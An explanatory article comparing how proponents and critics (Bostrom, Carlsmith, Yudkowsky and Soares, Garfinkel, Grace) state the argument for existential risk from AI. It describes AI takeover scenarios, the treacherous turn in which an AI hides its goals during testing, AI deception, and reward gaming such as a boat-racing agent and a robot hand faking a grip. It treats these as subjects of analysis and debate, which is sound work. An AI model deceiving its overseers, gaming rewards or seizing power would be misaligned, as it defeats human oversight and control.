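# How critics restate the argument for existential risk from AI, and whether they restate it fairly

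## The argument under dispute, as its proponents state it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could drive humanity extinct, or leave it alive but permanently unable to shape its own future. The worry is older than today's chatbots. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote two papers in 2008 on the "basic drives" he expected in any advanced AI system, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, developed related ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Leading researchers still disagree about the threat. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

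Critics usually restate the argument as a short list of premises, then say which premise fails. Whether such a list is fair depends on what the proponents wrote. Three statements matter most here: Bostrom's book; a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy; and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI has worked on the problem for two decades. All three statements use a few technical terms.

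### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent machine dictatorship would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would not be one if the survivors could rebuild.

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. An AI can also fail without being misaligned. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because it misjudged a price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the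 cause was a lack of competence rather than the AI's goals.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a brilliant AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a fully rational or wise being would have better aims. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install.

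Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI that wanted only to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or pay for computing. Bostrom writes that the shared means help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents, though not necessarily all, are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal is to do nothing, for example, would have little use for money.

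A discontinuity is a sudden large jump in AI capability, as opposed to fast but gradual growth. An example from MIRI's *The Problem* is the board game Go, where within a single year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The "soft takeoff" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* is the gradual alternative: something like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder take over the world.)

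### Bostrom: the first system wins

Bostrom did not write his argument out as numbered premises. John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), pieced it together from the book's eighth chapter, which asks whether doom is the default outcome. In slightly shortened form:

1. The first superintelligence, because it is first, could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences and so shape the future of life from Earth.
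2. Almost any level of intelligence is consistent with almost any final goal, so nobody can assume that this system would be benevolent.
3. Whatever its final goal, it would probably converge on certain useful sub-goals, including open-ended acquisition of resources.
4. Human beings consist of useful resources and depend on many more for their survival.
5. Therefore the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

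Bostrom's summary of the first three steps is weaker than the chapter's title. He writes that the system *may* have the power to shape the future, *could easily* have goals unlike ours, and *would likely* have reasons to acquire resources. "May" and "could" support the conclusion that catastrophe is possible, but not that it is the default outcome. Betz (2017), who reconstructs the argument as an argument map in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, uses an intermediate wording. He describes existential catastrophe as a "plausible default outcome" of an explosive growth in machine intelligence, which he treats as a serious possibility.

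Bostrom gives two reasons to think that an AI with harmful goals is plausible by default, not merely possible. The first, from the 2012 paper, is that it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as counting sand or maximising paperclips, than a human-like set of values. The second is that goals that look humane can also go wrong. An excerpt from the book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives good answers and earns money, because nothing else works. Once it is clever enough, it finds that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

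Proponents also argue that testing an AI first would not show that it is safe. An AI with bad goals and enough understanding would see that its best strategy is to behave well until humans can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the later switch to pursuing those goals a treacherous turn. One should therefore expect both safe and unsafe systems to behave well in tests. Danaher was uneasy at the implication that no amount of testing could rule out the danger.

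Premise 1 makes Bostrom's version distinctive. He expected the growth of machine intelligence to speed up sharply once machines do most of the improving themselves, but he did not think the leading project's victory depended on that alone. A 2020 blog summary of the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* quotes him as allowing that the project might gain its decisive advantage even without a fast take-off.

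### Carlsmith: six premises with numbers

Carlsmith wanted a version of the argument that left out much of this. He put less weight than earlier writers on very rapid capability growth, self-improving AI systems, and one actor coming to dominate the world. He also avoided treating AI systems as utility maximisers, agents that always take the action they expect to score highest on one fixed measure. The core of his argument, as he puts it in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that people are learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species" without knowing whether they can control it.

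His premises concern the period up to 2070. The percentage after each is the probability he originally gave it, assuming all the premises before it are true.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve: 65%.
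2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
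6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all the premises hold: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051. Carlsmith therefore estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070.

The lowest figures are on premises 3 and 5, for different reasons. Premise 3 concerns the difficulty of building a system that behaves well on the inputs it will actually meet. Carlsmith thought it very hard to build one that would behave well on every physically possible input, but he was much less sure about this weaker requirement, since developers can also limit a system's abilities and control its circumstances. The doubt about premise 5 is that the harm would have to go much further than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost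 of Hurricane Katrina, before all of humanity lost control. Governments and companies might well react to the earlier damage in time.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the total. When he put low and high estimates into the same six premises, the product ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he revised the overall figure to above 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. The estimate could double without a dramatic change in his views, since raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each, with everything else fixed, would take the product past 10%.

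Other people could now put in their own numbers, and several did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's figures and later thought 4% was more accurate. Soares, who later co-wrote the 2025 book, thought Carlsmith's estimate was too low. His first objection was to the timing, because he expected such systems considerably sooner. The comparison of different premise sets covers the separate dispute over whether multiplying the probabilities of many premises is misleading.

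### Yudkowsky and Soares: a conditional claim

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is for a general audience and contains no such calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Resources for Introduction*, describe the book as covering the entire core argument, so it is reasonable to hold them to its steps. Following AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and, for the first step, MIRI's separate statement of the same case, these are:

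1. AI progress does not stop at the human level, so machines can become far more capable than any person.
2. Developers grow AI systems and do not engineer them: training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody understands the result.
3. Training on outward behaviour therefore does not control which internal drives a system acquires.
4. Out of all the drives that could emerge, those that fit human flourishing under all circumstances are a vanishingly small set, so the system will almost certainly have others, and it will pursue them persistently.
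5. Pursuing them will take resources that humans need, and in a conflict the humans would lose.
6. Therefore, if anyone builds superhuman AI by such methods, everyone dies.

For step 3, proponents rely on an analogy with evolution, which shaped people to seek calories but produced people who invent calorie-free sweeteners. Step 5 doesn't require the AI to be malicious. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear their forests because they want the land. Step 5 also doesn't require a forecast of how the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human, where one can be sure of the result without being able to predict a single move. They call the result an "easy call", in contrast to the hard calls about when and how.

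MIRI explains more explicitly than Bostrom why such a system would have goals at all. Its researchers hold that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since long tasks present obstacles that the system has to keep finding ways around. They call this goal-oriented behaviour, and the bar for it is fairly low. An AI meets it, even without human-like desires, if it keeps changing the world to bring about one particular result in the long run. Carlsmith's counterpart is planning based on a model of the world, and he is more cautious about whether useful work requires it. He assigns a fifth of the probability on his premise 2 to the possibility that it often does not, for instance because sets of specialised systems do the work between them.

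The conclusion is sweeping but conditional. *Book Review* takes it to apply if superintelligence is built under anything like present conditions with anything close to current techniques, and would add "probably" before "dies". MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

Nearly all of the gap between that 90% and Carlsmith's 5% comes from the later steps of the argument, on how hard it is to give an AI acceptable goals and on whether people could recover once some systems had gone wrong. Different expectations about how soon the technology will arrive explain little of it, since granting Carlsmith's first premise outright raises his original product only from about 5% to 8%. Granting the second as well brings it to about 10%.

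### What the three have in common

| Premise | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can surpass humans in ways that bring power | Yes | Yes, in some tasks | Yes, in all |
| Such AI will pursue goals | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| Its goals may well conflict with ours | Yes | Yes | Yes, almost certainly |
| Conflicting goals lead it to seek power or resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
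| It could defeat human resistance | Yes | Yes, 40% | Yes, certainly |
| One system gains an early lead over all rivals | Yes | No | No |
| Strong incentives lead people to deploy it | No | Yes | No |
| Disempowerment without extinction is a catastrophe | No | Yes | No |
| Current training cannot fix an AI's goals | No | No, only as support for premise 3 | Yes |

The upper five rows are the shared argument, and each of the lower four belongs to only one version. A "no" means that the conclusion does not rest on the premise, though the writer may still believe the premise. MIRI expects superintelligence to quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans, which does not require a single system to outrun all the other machines. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss the race between companies at length, but they do not need it as a premise because their claim begins with "if".

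Even in the rows they share, the proponents' claims differ in strength. In the third row, Bostrom argues mainly from the wide range of possible goals, Carlsmith compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks, and Yudkowsky and Soares assert near-certainty. An objection that defeats Yudkowsky and Soares's claim may not affect Carlsmith's.

### Why critics restate it, and how a restatement fails

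A critic of a book like Bostrom's has little choice but to restate the argument, because the premises are scattered over several chapters, mixed with scenarios and asides, and someone has to decide which sentences support the conclusion. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) reduces the 272 pages of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to three questions. Restating the argument as a numbered list also shows where readers disagree, since two people who reject the conclusion may reject different steps.

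In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad repeats Carlsmith's six premises nearly word for word and says he made two changes, adding labels and dropping the condition that each premise assumes the ones before it. Dropping the condition doesn't affect the logic of the argument, since all six premises must be true either way. But it would matter to anyone who assigned probabilities to them, because Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is the chance of human disempowerment in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and the chance without that assumption is far lower. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) departs further from Carlsmith. It replaces his third premise, which compares two kinds of difficulty, with a prediction that some capable AI systems will develop misaligned goals. That prediction is easier to look for in experiments and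 easier to satisfy.

A restatement can go wrong by attributing a premise that the argument does not need. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* has Yudkowsky and Soares believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. The first "inevitably" has some basis, since MIRI's 90% figure makes sense only if somebody is very likely to build such machines. But the book's argument does not depend on it, and the last part of the book is about how to prevent anyone from building them. Refuting that premise would not undermine the book's conclusion. Carlsmith similarly objects that others sometimes treat a sudden, concentrated take-off as essential to the basic argument, which he does not. A critic could more fairly attribute such a premise to Bostrom, whose argument does assume that one system gains an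 early lead. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument also does not require machines to be conscious or have humanlike desires.

Critics and proponents sometimes disagree about how strong a premise has to be. Betz's version of instrumental convergence covers all superintelligent systems, whatever their final goals, while Bostrom's 2012 definition covers only "many intelligent agents." The stronger version may be fair, though it looks unfair, if the conclusion does not follow from the weaker one. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that proponents need a strong form of the thesis and have defended only weaker ones. A proponent who calls the stronger version unfair would have to show how the weaker one is enough.

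The opposite mistake is to drop a premise that matters, such as the premise that humans would lose power if AI systems gained it. According to Bales, most discussion tries to establish that AI systems might gain enormous power, then concludes directly that humans would lose theirs. But one party can gain power without another losing it. A basketball coach, for example, has power over the players and may leave them better able to do what they want. Bales separates three things humans could lose: freedom from illegitimate control, the capacity to build a decent life, and influence over where civilisation goes. He concludes that the most radical losses would require extremely strong forms of AI power, for which the case is still speculative. A restatement that ends at "AI will seek and gain power" omits this premise, which makes the argument look less open to objection than it is.

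Dropping premises can also weaken the argument. Bales and colleagues separately address why anyone would deploy a dangerous system, and their answers include commercial competition and systems that appear safe until they are in use. Without those answers, the argument seems to depend on foolish engineers, and a critic can easily dismiss it. The argument about runaway AI also doesn't cover every existential risk from AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible, when the power that such technology would give people might be dangerous enough. Carlsmith deliberately set aside scenarios where the danger comes from people using that power, so disproving all six of his premises would not rule them out.

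## The argument as a sudden jump by a single system

Ben Garfinkel began studying AI risk because *Superintelligence* convinced him, but he came to doubt its argument while working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk to a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good), he said that the published case was "not decisive". The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours later published a long interview with him, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), and he answered readers' questions about it in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*.

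He concentrated on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's version because it was by far the most detailed and had drawn many people, including him, into the field. Newer arguments existed, but most consisted of only a few blog posts.

### A brain in a box

In the talk, Garfinkel described a standard disaster scenario in which one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or any person. Its makers then give it a goal that turns out to be too simple, and the system pursues it in ways they never intended. In the usual toy example, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent AI on his doorstep with a slot for a goal. He writes "maximize paperclip production", and the AI takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

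In the interview, Garfinkel split the jump in two. First, over perhaps a day or a month, the world goes from having only narrow AI systems of little consequence to having one system with roughly the mental abilities of a person. He called this the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase. Then that system quickly becomes far more intelligent than any human, for instance by running on more hardware or improving its own code. Proponents had written a good deal about the second jump, but Garfinkel complained that they mostly took the first for granted. As far as he remembered, Bostrom's book did not directly discuss how likely the first jump was.

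Garfinkel had good reason to attribute to Bostrom an assumption that Bostrom did not state. If AI advances task by task, the first system that can do everything a person can do will appear in a world that already contains many powerful systems, some of them superhuman in their own fields. It would have to outcompete all of them to dominate the world. But Bostrom also allowed that a leading project might win without a fast take-off, so Garfinkel's reconstruction makes the argument depend on suddenness somewhat more than Bostrom did.

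Garfinkel described two other possible futures. In one, AI systems gradually become able to do more tasks, and individual systems gradually become more general. In the other, which he took from his colleague Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, specialised systems keep doing most of the work because they often outperform general ones. He thought the most likely outcome was a mixture too messy to describe.

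### Why the jump mattered

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who also worked at the institute, writes that Bostrom treats the alignment problem as the source of the danger, assumes a discontinuity, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The discontinuity supports the conclusion in three ways.

The claim that one system could gain a decisive lead depends most obviously on a sudden jump. If each system is only a little better than the one before, the second-best system is never far behind the best. One of Garfinkel's questioners suggested that a lead of a few months might be enough, because a general system in charge of many narrow ones could make all of them more effective. Garfinkel answered that smoother progress makes this scenario harder to argue for, though he was unsure how large a jump it would need.

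A sudden jump also rules out trial and error. The first system able to cause a catastrophe is unlike anything its developers have handled, so they have no smaller failures to learn from. The jump makes a treacherous turn more plausible too, because with gradual progress one would expect weaker systems to try to hide their goals and fail.

Garfinkel's first objection is that these three supports disappear if progress is gradual. People could see the changes coming and build institutions to deal with them. He admitted that foresight does not guarantee action, citing climate change, but he still thought a slow change in climate much better than an overnight one. Developers would also see safety problems in systems too weak to do lasting damage, and could test remedies on them. They could also use AI tools that do not exist today to inspect or restrain later systems.

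Garfinkel's example of an early warning was a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grip an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be gripping. This is a weak example of lying, since a system can learn a position that scores well without any idea of who is watching. But his argument does not depend on this case. He expected millions of AI systems to be in use, and thought that even if a deception worked 90% of the time, people would eventually catch some. Twenty independent attempts with that success rate would all succeed only about 12% of the time.

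A proponent can answer, in line with Bostrom's treacherous turn, that the attempts would not be independent, because a capable system would wait until it was nearly sure to succeed. Garfinkel replied that systems would probably not acquire that judgement all at once. He supposed that people learn to lie well by lying often as children and often getting caught. His reply is reasonable if abilities grow slowly and many systems are in use, but he acknowledged that all these considerations become weaker as progress becomes more discontinuous.

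Garfinkel listed three reasons people had given him for expecting a sudden jump. Human intelligence seems to have appeared quickly by evolutionary standards, since few generations separate the ancestors we share with chimpanzees from a species that can reach the moon. Some people expect a single insight to unlock general intelligence, as Yudkowsky had argued against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Others think that computing power drives progress and that the amount needed to match the brain is not far off.

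Garfinkel found none of these arguments written up at any length, and preferred to rely on the general pattern that technologies improve piecemeal. He put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic scenario below 10%, a figure he called "somewhat made up". He thought there was at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, but less than a 5% chance that, if it did, the shift would take two years or less. When he circulated these views, some readers told him it was unfair to discount arguments merely because nobody had published them in detail. They had a point, since an argument's length is poor evidence of whether it is true, but outsiders cannot check an argument that exists only in conversation.

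### Whether capability and goals come separately

Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis and dismissed the objection that a superintelligent AI would be too clever to turn the world into paperclips. But he rejected the further idea that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate projects for developers. On that view, capability advances at its own pace, and somebody must work out by a deadline how to install the right goals.

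In Garfinkel's loose sense, a system has a goal if it is useful to explain its behaviour as trying to do something. The metal strip in a thermostat makes it act as if it is trying to keep the temperature steady and also enables it to do so. The rules that programmers wrote for Deep Blue, the chess computer, gave it both the aim of winning and the skill to win. A system in reinforcement learning, where developers reward certain behaviour, starts out acting more or less at random, and its apparent aims and its skill develop together. Garfinkel granted that a system's goals and skill can be separated to some degree. He suspected that a minus sign in the right place could turn Deep Blue into a program that tries to lose but is still fairly capable.

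His main illustration was a house-cleaning robot whose developers reward it only for reducing dust. As it learns, it begins to throw away dusty valuables and tear open cushions. The developers notice this long before the robot is clever enough to threaten anyone, and nobody would buy it. To make a robot that people want, they first have to find a way to teach it what people care about, for example through human feedback. Companies would then have a commercial reason to do alignment research, because they would need it to build useful AI, and the deadline would be less pressing.

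Garfinkel's argument is weakest for systems whose mistakes are hard to see. He borrowed the example of an AI that plans cities from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Developers might make enough progress for the plans to look sensible but not enough for them to be good. Garfinkel called this an "unhappy valley" and did not claim that developers would always avoid it.

One questioner argued to Garfinkel that if capability and goals are entangled, the situation may be worse. People might know exactly which goals they wanted an AI to have, but find that the only training methods that worked gave it other ones. Garfinkel replied that nobody sane would want to deploy such a system, which left only states building doomsday weapons and groups that wanted to destroy the world. He thought both unlikely. His reply assumes that the fault would be obvious. Another questioner asked about an AI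 that seemed aligned throughout training but turned out not to be once it was more powerful than its makers, a situation no training environment could fully reproduce.

Garfinkel replied that a promising method of teaching human preferences would have to produce a system willing to kill people on a massive scale, and developers would have to miss the problem in every earlier system they had trained with it. He doubted both, but said his doubt about the second was closely tied to his expectation of gradual progress. So the second objection depends partly on the first, and someone who expects a jump has less reason to be reassured by the house-cleaning robot.

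### What most possible goals can show

Garfinkel's third objection is to a prediction people often draw from instrumental convergence, that the systems people build will probably seek power because most goals would lead a capable system to do so. He argued that the share of possible designs with some property is a poor guide to the designs people will actually make. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet aeroplanes fly with them shut. Most possible preferences about the matter in a room would involve tearing its contents apart, yet humans, who evolved without a designer, seldom want to do that.

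The outcome depends on the process that selects among the possibilities. Garfinkel's impression, as a non-expert, was that small changes to the numbers inside a neural network usually produce small changes in behaviour, so training approaches what developers want in small steps. A system that murders people for their atoms would be far from what they want.

The objection removes one reason to expect that training will select bad goals, but it doesn't show that training will select good ones. Reasons for optimism have to come from Garfinkel's claims about gradual progress and about capability and goals developing together. Proponents had also begun to describe how training could select bad goals. In 2019, researchers at MIRI and elsewhere argued that training might give a system goals of its own that merely coincide with the intended ones until circumstances change, which they called mesa-optimisation.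 Garfinkel said that the idea was recent and that he did not properly understand it, but he treated it as the main reply that safety researchers would make to him.

He also complained that the classic thought experiments were hard to connect with real machine learning. In many of them an AI takes an English sentence literally, whereas a system that learned from people's responses to requests would presumably learn how people usually interpret them. One reader found the connection easier to make. He replaced Bostrom's "agent" with "deep RL agent", meaning a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and found that instrumental convergence still seemed to apply, for example to the algorithm that chooses what users see on Facebook. Garfinkel agreed that the thesis carried over but expected no disaster from this algorithm, because a system rewarded for one short browsing session has no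 reason to plan far ahead. The reader replied that a post that provokes hours of quarrelling today may drive the user away for months, so Facebook has a reason to reward the system for long-run results. He seems right about the incentive, but it doesn't follow that such a system would become dangerous.

### Risk without a jump

By 2019 several proponents had stopped relying on a discontinuity. Adamczewski sorted their arguments by the features of Bostrom's that they kept:

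| Feature | Bostrom | Christiano and Katja Grace | Misuse, war and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem as the source of risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discontinuity | Yes | No | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Likely | Left open | Rarely on that scale |

Christiano and Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued that if companies spread advanced AI through the economy before anyone has solved the alignment problem, human values will gradually lose their influence on the future. The last column covers the fears that people might misuse AI, that AI might make war between great powers more likely, and that competition might erode what people value. None of these fears depends on a sudden jump or a misaligned system.

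A summary posted in reply to Adamczewski explains why Christiano's kind of argument does not depend on a discontinuity. One system has to be far ahead of the next most capable system to seize a decisive advantage, but for humans to lose control, it's enough that AI systems in general are far ahead of them. Garfinkel himself agreed that having many misaligned systems would be no protection, and said that endangered gorillas should not count on wars between human communities to keep them safe. He thought the benefit of gradual progress was that it gave people warnings and practice, and he put little weight on power being spread among many machines.

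Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, dropped even the assumption that AI will be more intelligent than people. In Podchaser's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), a transcript of an interview, he says one can make the entire case for extreme concern with AIs only as capable as the most capable humans. Because people can copy software, there would soon be a vast number of these AIs. They could work on making themselves cheaper to run, which would allow still more copies, creating a feedback loop without a sudden leap in intelligence.

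None of this explains why people would not fix the trouble early if it builds up slowly, which is Garfinkel's point. One reason, given in the same summary of Adamczewski's paper, is that an early system might be visibly misaligned and hard to repair, yet useful enough for people to keep using it. The summary's writer still expected humanity to cope, mostly out of general faith in people's ability to deal with problems, but regretted having no specific account of how. Another commenter doubted that gradual change would be slow enough. He imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter disagreement after each one, bans in some countries and faster research in others. He was confident about safety only if the change took something like 200 years. Neither commenter refutes Garfinkel, but both show that he must assume that warnings would come and that people would act on them.

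Some proponents have given up the faster version of the argument, but MIRI still describes a loop in which AI systems improve themselves and so become better at improving themselves.

### Whether new arguments discredit the old ones

In 2018 Garfinkel warned effective altruists to watch for "justification drift". If a community stays interested in AI while its stated reasons keep changing, he said, those reasons may not be driving the interest. He compared this to a dashboard warning light, a sign that the driver should look under the bonnet. A sympathetic reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, agreed that proponents needed to clarify and strengthen their case. It blamed the lack of good critics, since many machine-learning researchers found the arguments so obviously wrong that they did not examine them closely.

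Others denied that there had been much drift. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, told Garfinkel that readers of the forum LessWrong had noticed problems with the classic arguments years before, and that his own pessimism had never depended mainly on those arguments. Another commenter remembered few individuals changing their minds, and thought that new people had arrived with different opinions. Sammy Martin, a reader who had written on the same question, thought the classic arguments were correct in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally to the real world. He said any argument for AI risk still needs orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventually fast progress, along with further assumptions. He compared the change to the early growth of a scientific field, where a vague picture gets filled in.

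Garfinkel accepted part of this. He said that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, as proponents traditionally stated them, were not wrong but were far from sufficient for a high level of risk. He also saw an "intuitive core" common to the old and new arguments, which is that people cannot stop AI systems that are more powerful than they are and want different things, and that it may be hard to make sure no important difference in goals remains. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* supports this reading by listing Bostrom's book and Christiano's later writing as favourable discussions of a single argument, about competent AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare.

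But he made an exception for the premise that growth would be sudden and localised. If that premise is wrong, the classic argument contains a mistake and not just a gap, because adding other premises cannot correct a false one. He also did not think that new evidence explained the change in opinion, since people could have published the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and some did.

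Garfinkel's case is strong as a criticism of how the community reasoned, but much weaker as a criticism of its conclusion. If people accept a claim for a poor reason and later find a better one, the claim is no less likely than the better reason makes it. They should lose only the confidence that rested on the first reason alone. In 2020 that was a serious loss, because the replacement arguments were thin. Garfinkel's example was an exchange in which Hanson objected that nothing in the economics of delegation shows that smarter agents are more dangerous. Christiano replied, and the exchange mostly ended there.

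### How much risk was left

Garfinkel compared his position to that of someone who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published proof. The theorem may still be true and the proof may be repairable, but nobody should treat the theorem as settled. He said that his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI safety failure had fallen roughly tenfold. He put the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. Carlsmith's original estimate, which covered a shorter period, was 5%.

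Doubt about the jump cannot by itself produce a figure as low as Garfinkel's 1% or less. If a discontinuity had a 10% chance, the upper limit of his range, and would end in catastrophe half the time, it would contribute 5% on its own. A commenter on Adamczewski made the related point that many people who worried about a jump thought it less likely than not, but prepared for it anyway because so much was at stake. To reach his figure, Garfinkel also has to think that people would probably survive a jump, and this depends on his other two objections. He said his remaining concern rested mainly on the much more general argument that AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will probably be far more powerful, and the harm may grow with the power.

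He thought even his low estimate was "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern", and in 2018 he had guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. He advised only that someone already drawn to biology or climate policy should not switch to AI because of the arguments then in print. He stayed in the field, and by the time of Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023) he was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

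## Katja Grace's three claims: goal-directed, bad goals, able to overpower

Garfinkel could check his reconstruction against a book, but Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, tried to restate an argument that people worried about AI were repeating to one another and that no single text contained. In a footnote to *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives her source as "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) She says she came up with her objections without reviewing the literature, and warns that other people may already have filled some of the gaps she sees.

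Grace was an insider who had joined the community in 2009. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she says that she had long been trying to clarify the arguments. She thought Carlsmith had laid out the case more carefully than she did. But in an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini for their newsletter Future Matters, she was puzzled that people who love explicit reasoning had taken so long to write the case down. A restatement drawn from conversation may come closer to what people believe than one drawn from a book, but it is harder to check, and anyone who dislikes a premise can say that they never held it.

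### The case as she states it

By "superhuman" Grace means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her three claims, with the reasons she gives for each, are:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
   - Goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for instance commercially.
   - Training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it.
   - Coherence arguments may imply that a system with some tendency to pursue goals will come to pursue them more strongly.
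2. The outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
   - Goals that are both useful and safe seem hard to find. Nobody knows how to point an AI at human goals, and a near miss may be disastrous, because most goals give a reason to control everything and because a future shaped by almost-human values might contain almost nothing of value.
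   - Goals that are deadly but useful for a while seem easy to find. An AI that only maximises a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to harm society openly.
   - Even if people found an acceptable goal, they have no procedure for giving it to a powerful AI, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that training will produce a different one.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.
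   - They might do so rapidly, through extraordinary skill at technology and strategy or through recursive self-improvement.
   - Or they might do so gradually, because greater intelligence would bring them more power and resources than humans get.

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to fix them. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. An agent that noticed this would want to stop losing money. If it removed every such inconsistency, it would behave like a utility maximiser.

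Either of the two routes under the third claim is enough, so the argument no longer depends on the sudden jump that Garfinkel doubted. The list also omits some questions, such as whether anyone will build superhuman AI.

Grace raises sixteen objections: two to the first claim, four to the second, nine to the third and one to the argument as a whole. For each she sketches how the world might look if the objection were right. She told the podcast Hear This Idea that none of them is decisive. She thinks enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. She gave van der Merwe and Stafforini a figure of 7%, and in the podcast she mentioned a later calculation of about 19%. Both are far below MIRI's 90%.

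That October, the alignment researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that most of the gaps she describes either have answers elsewhere or disappear if the argument is changed slightly. They defend the claim that AI development without big advances in alignment would probably lead to an existential catastrophe eventually, but they do not estimate how likely those advances are or how soon the catastrophe would come. Someone could therefore accept their whole reply and still share Grace's verdict if they expect the advances to arrive in time.

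### Which kind of goal-directedness people would pay for

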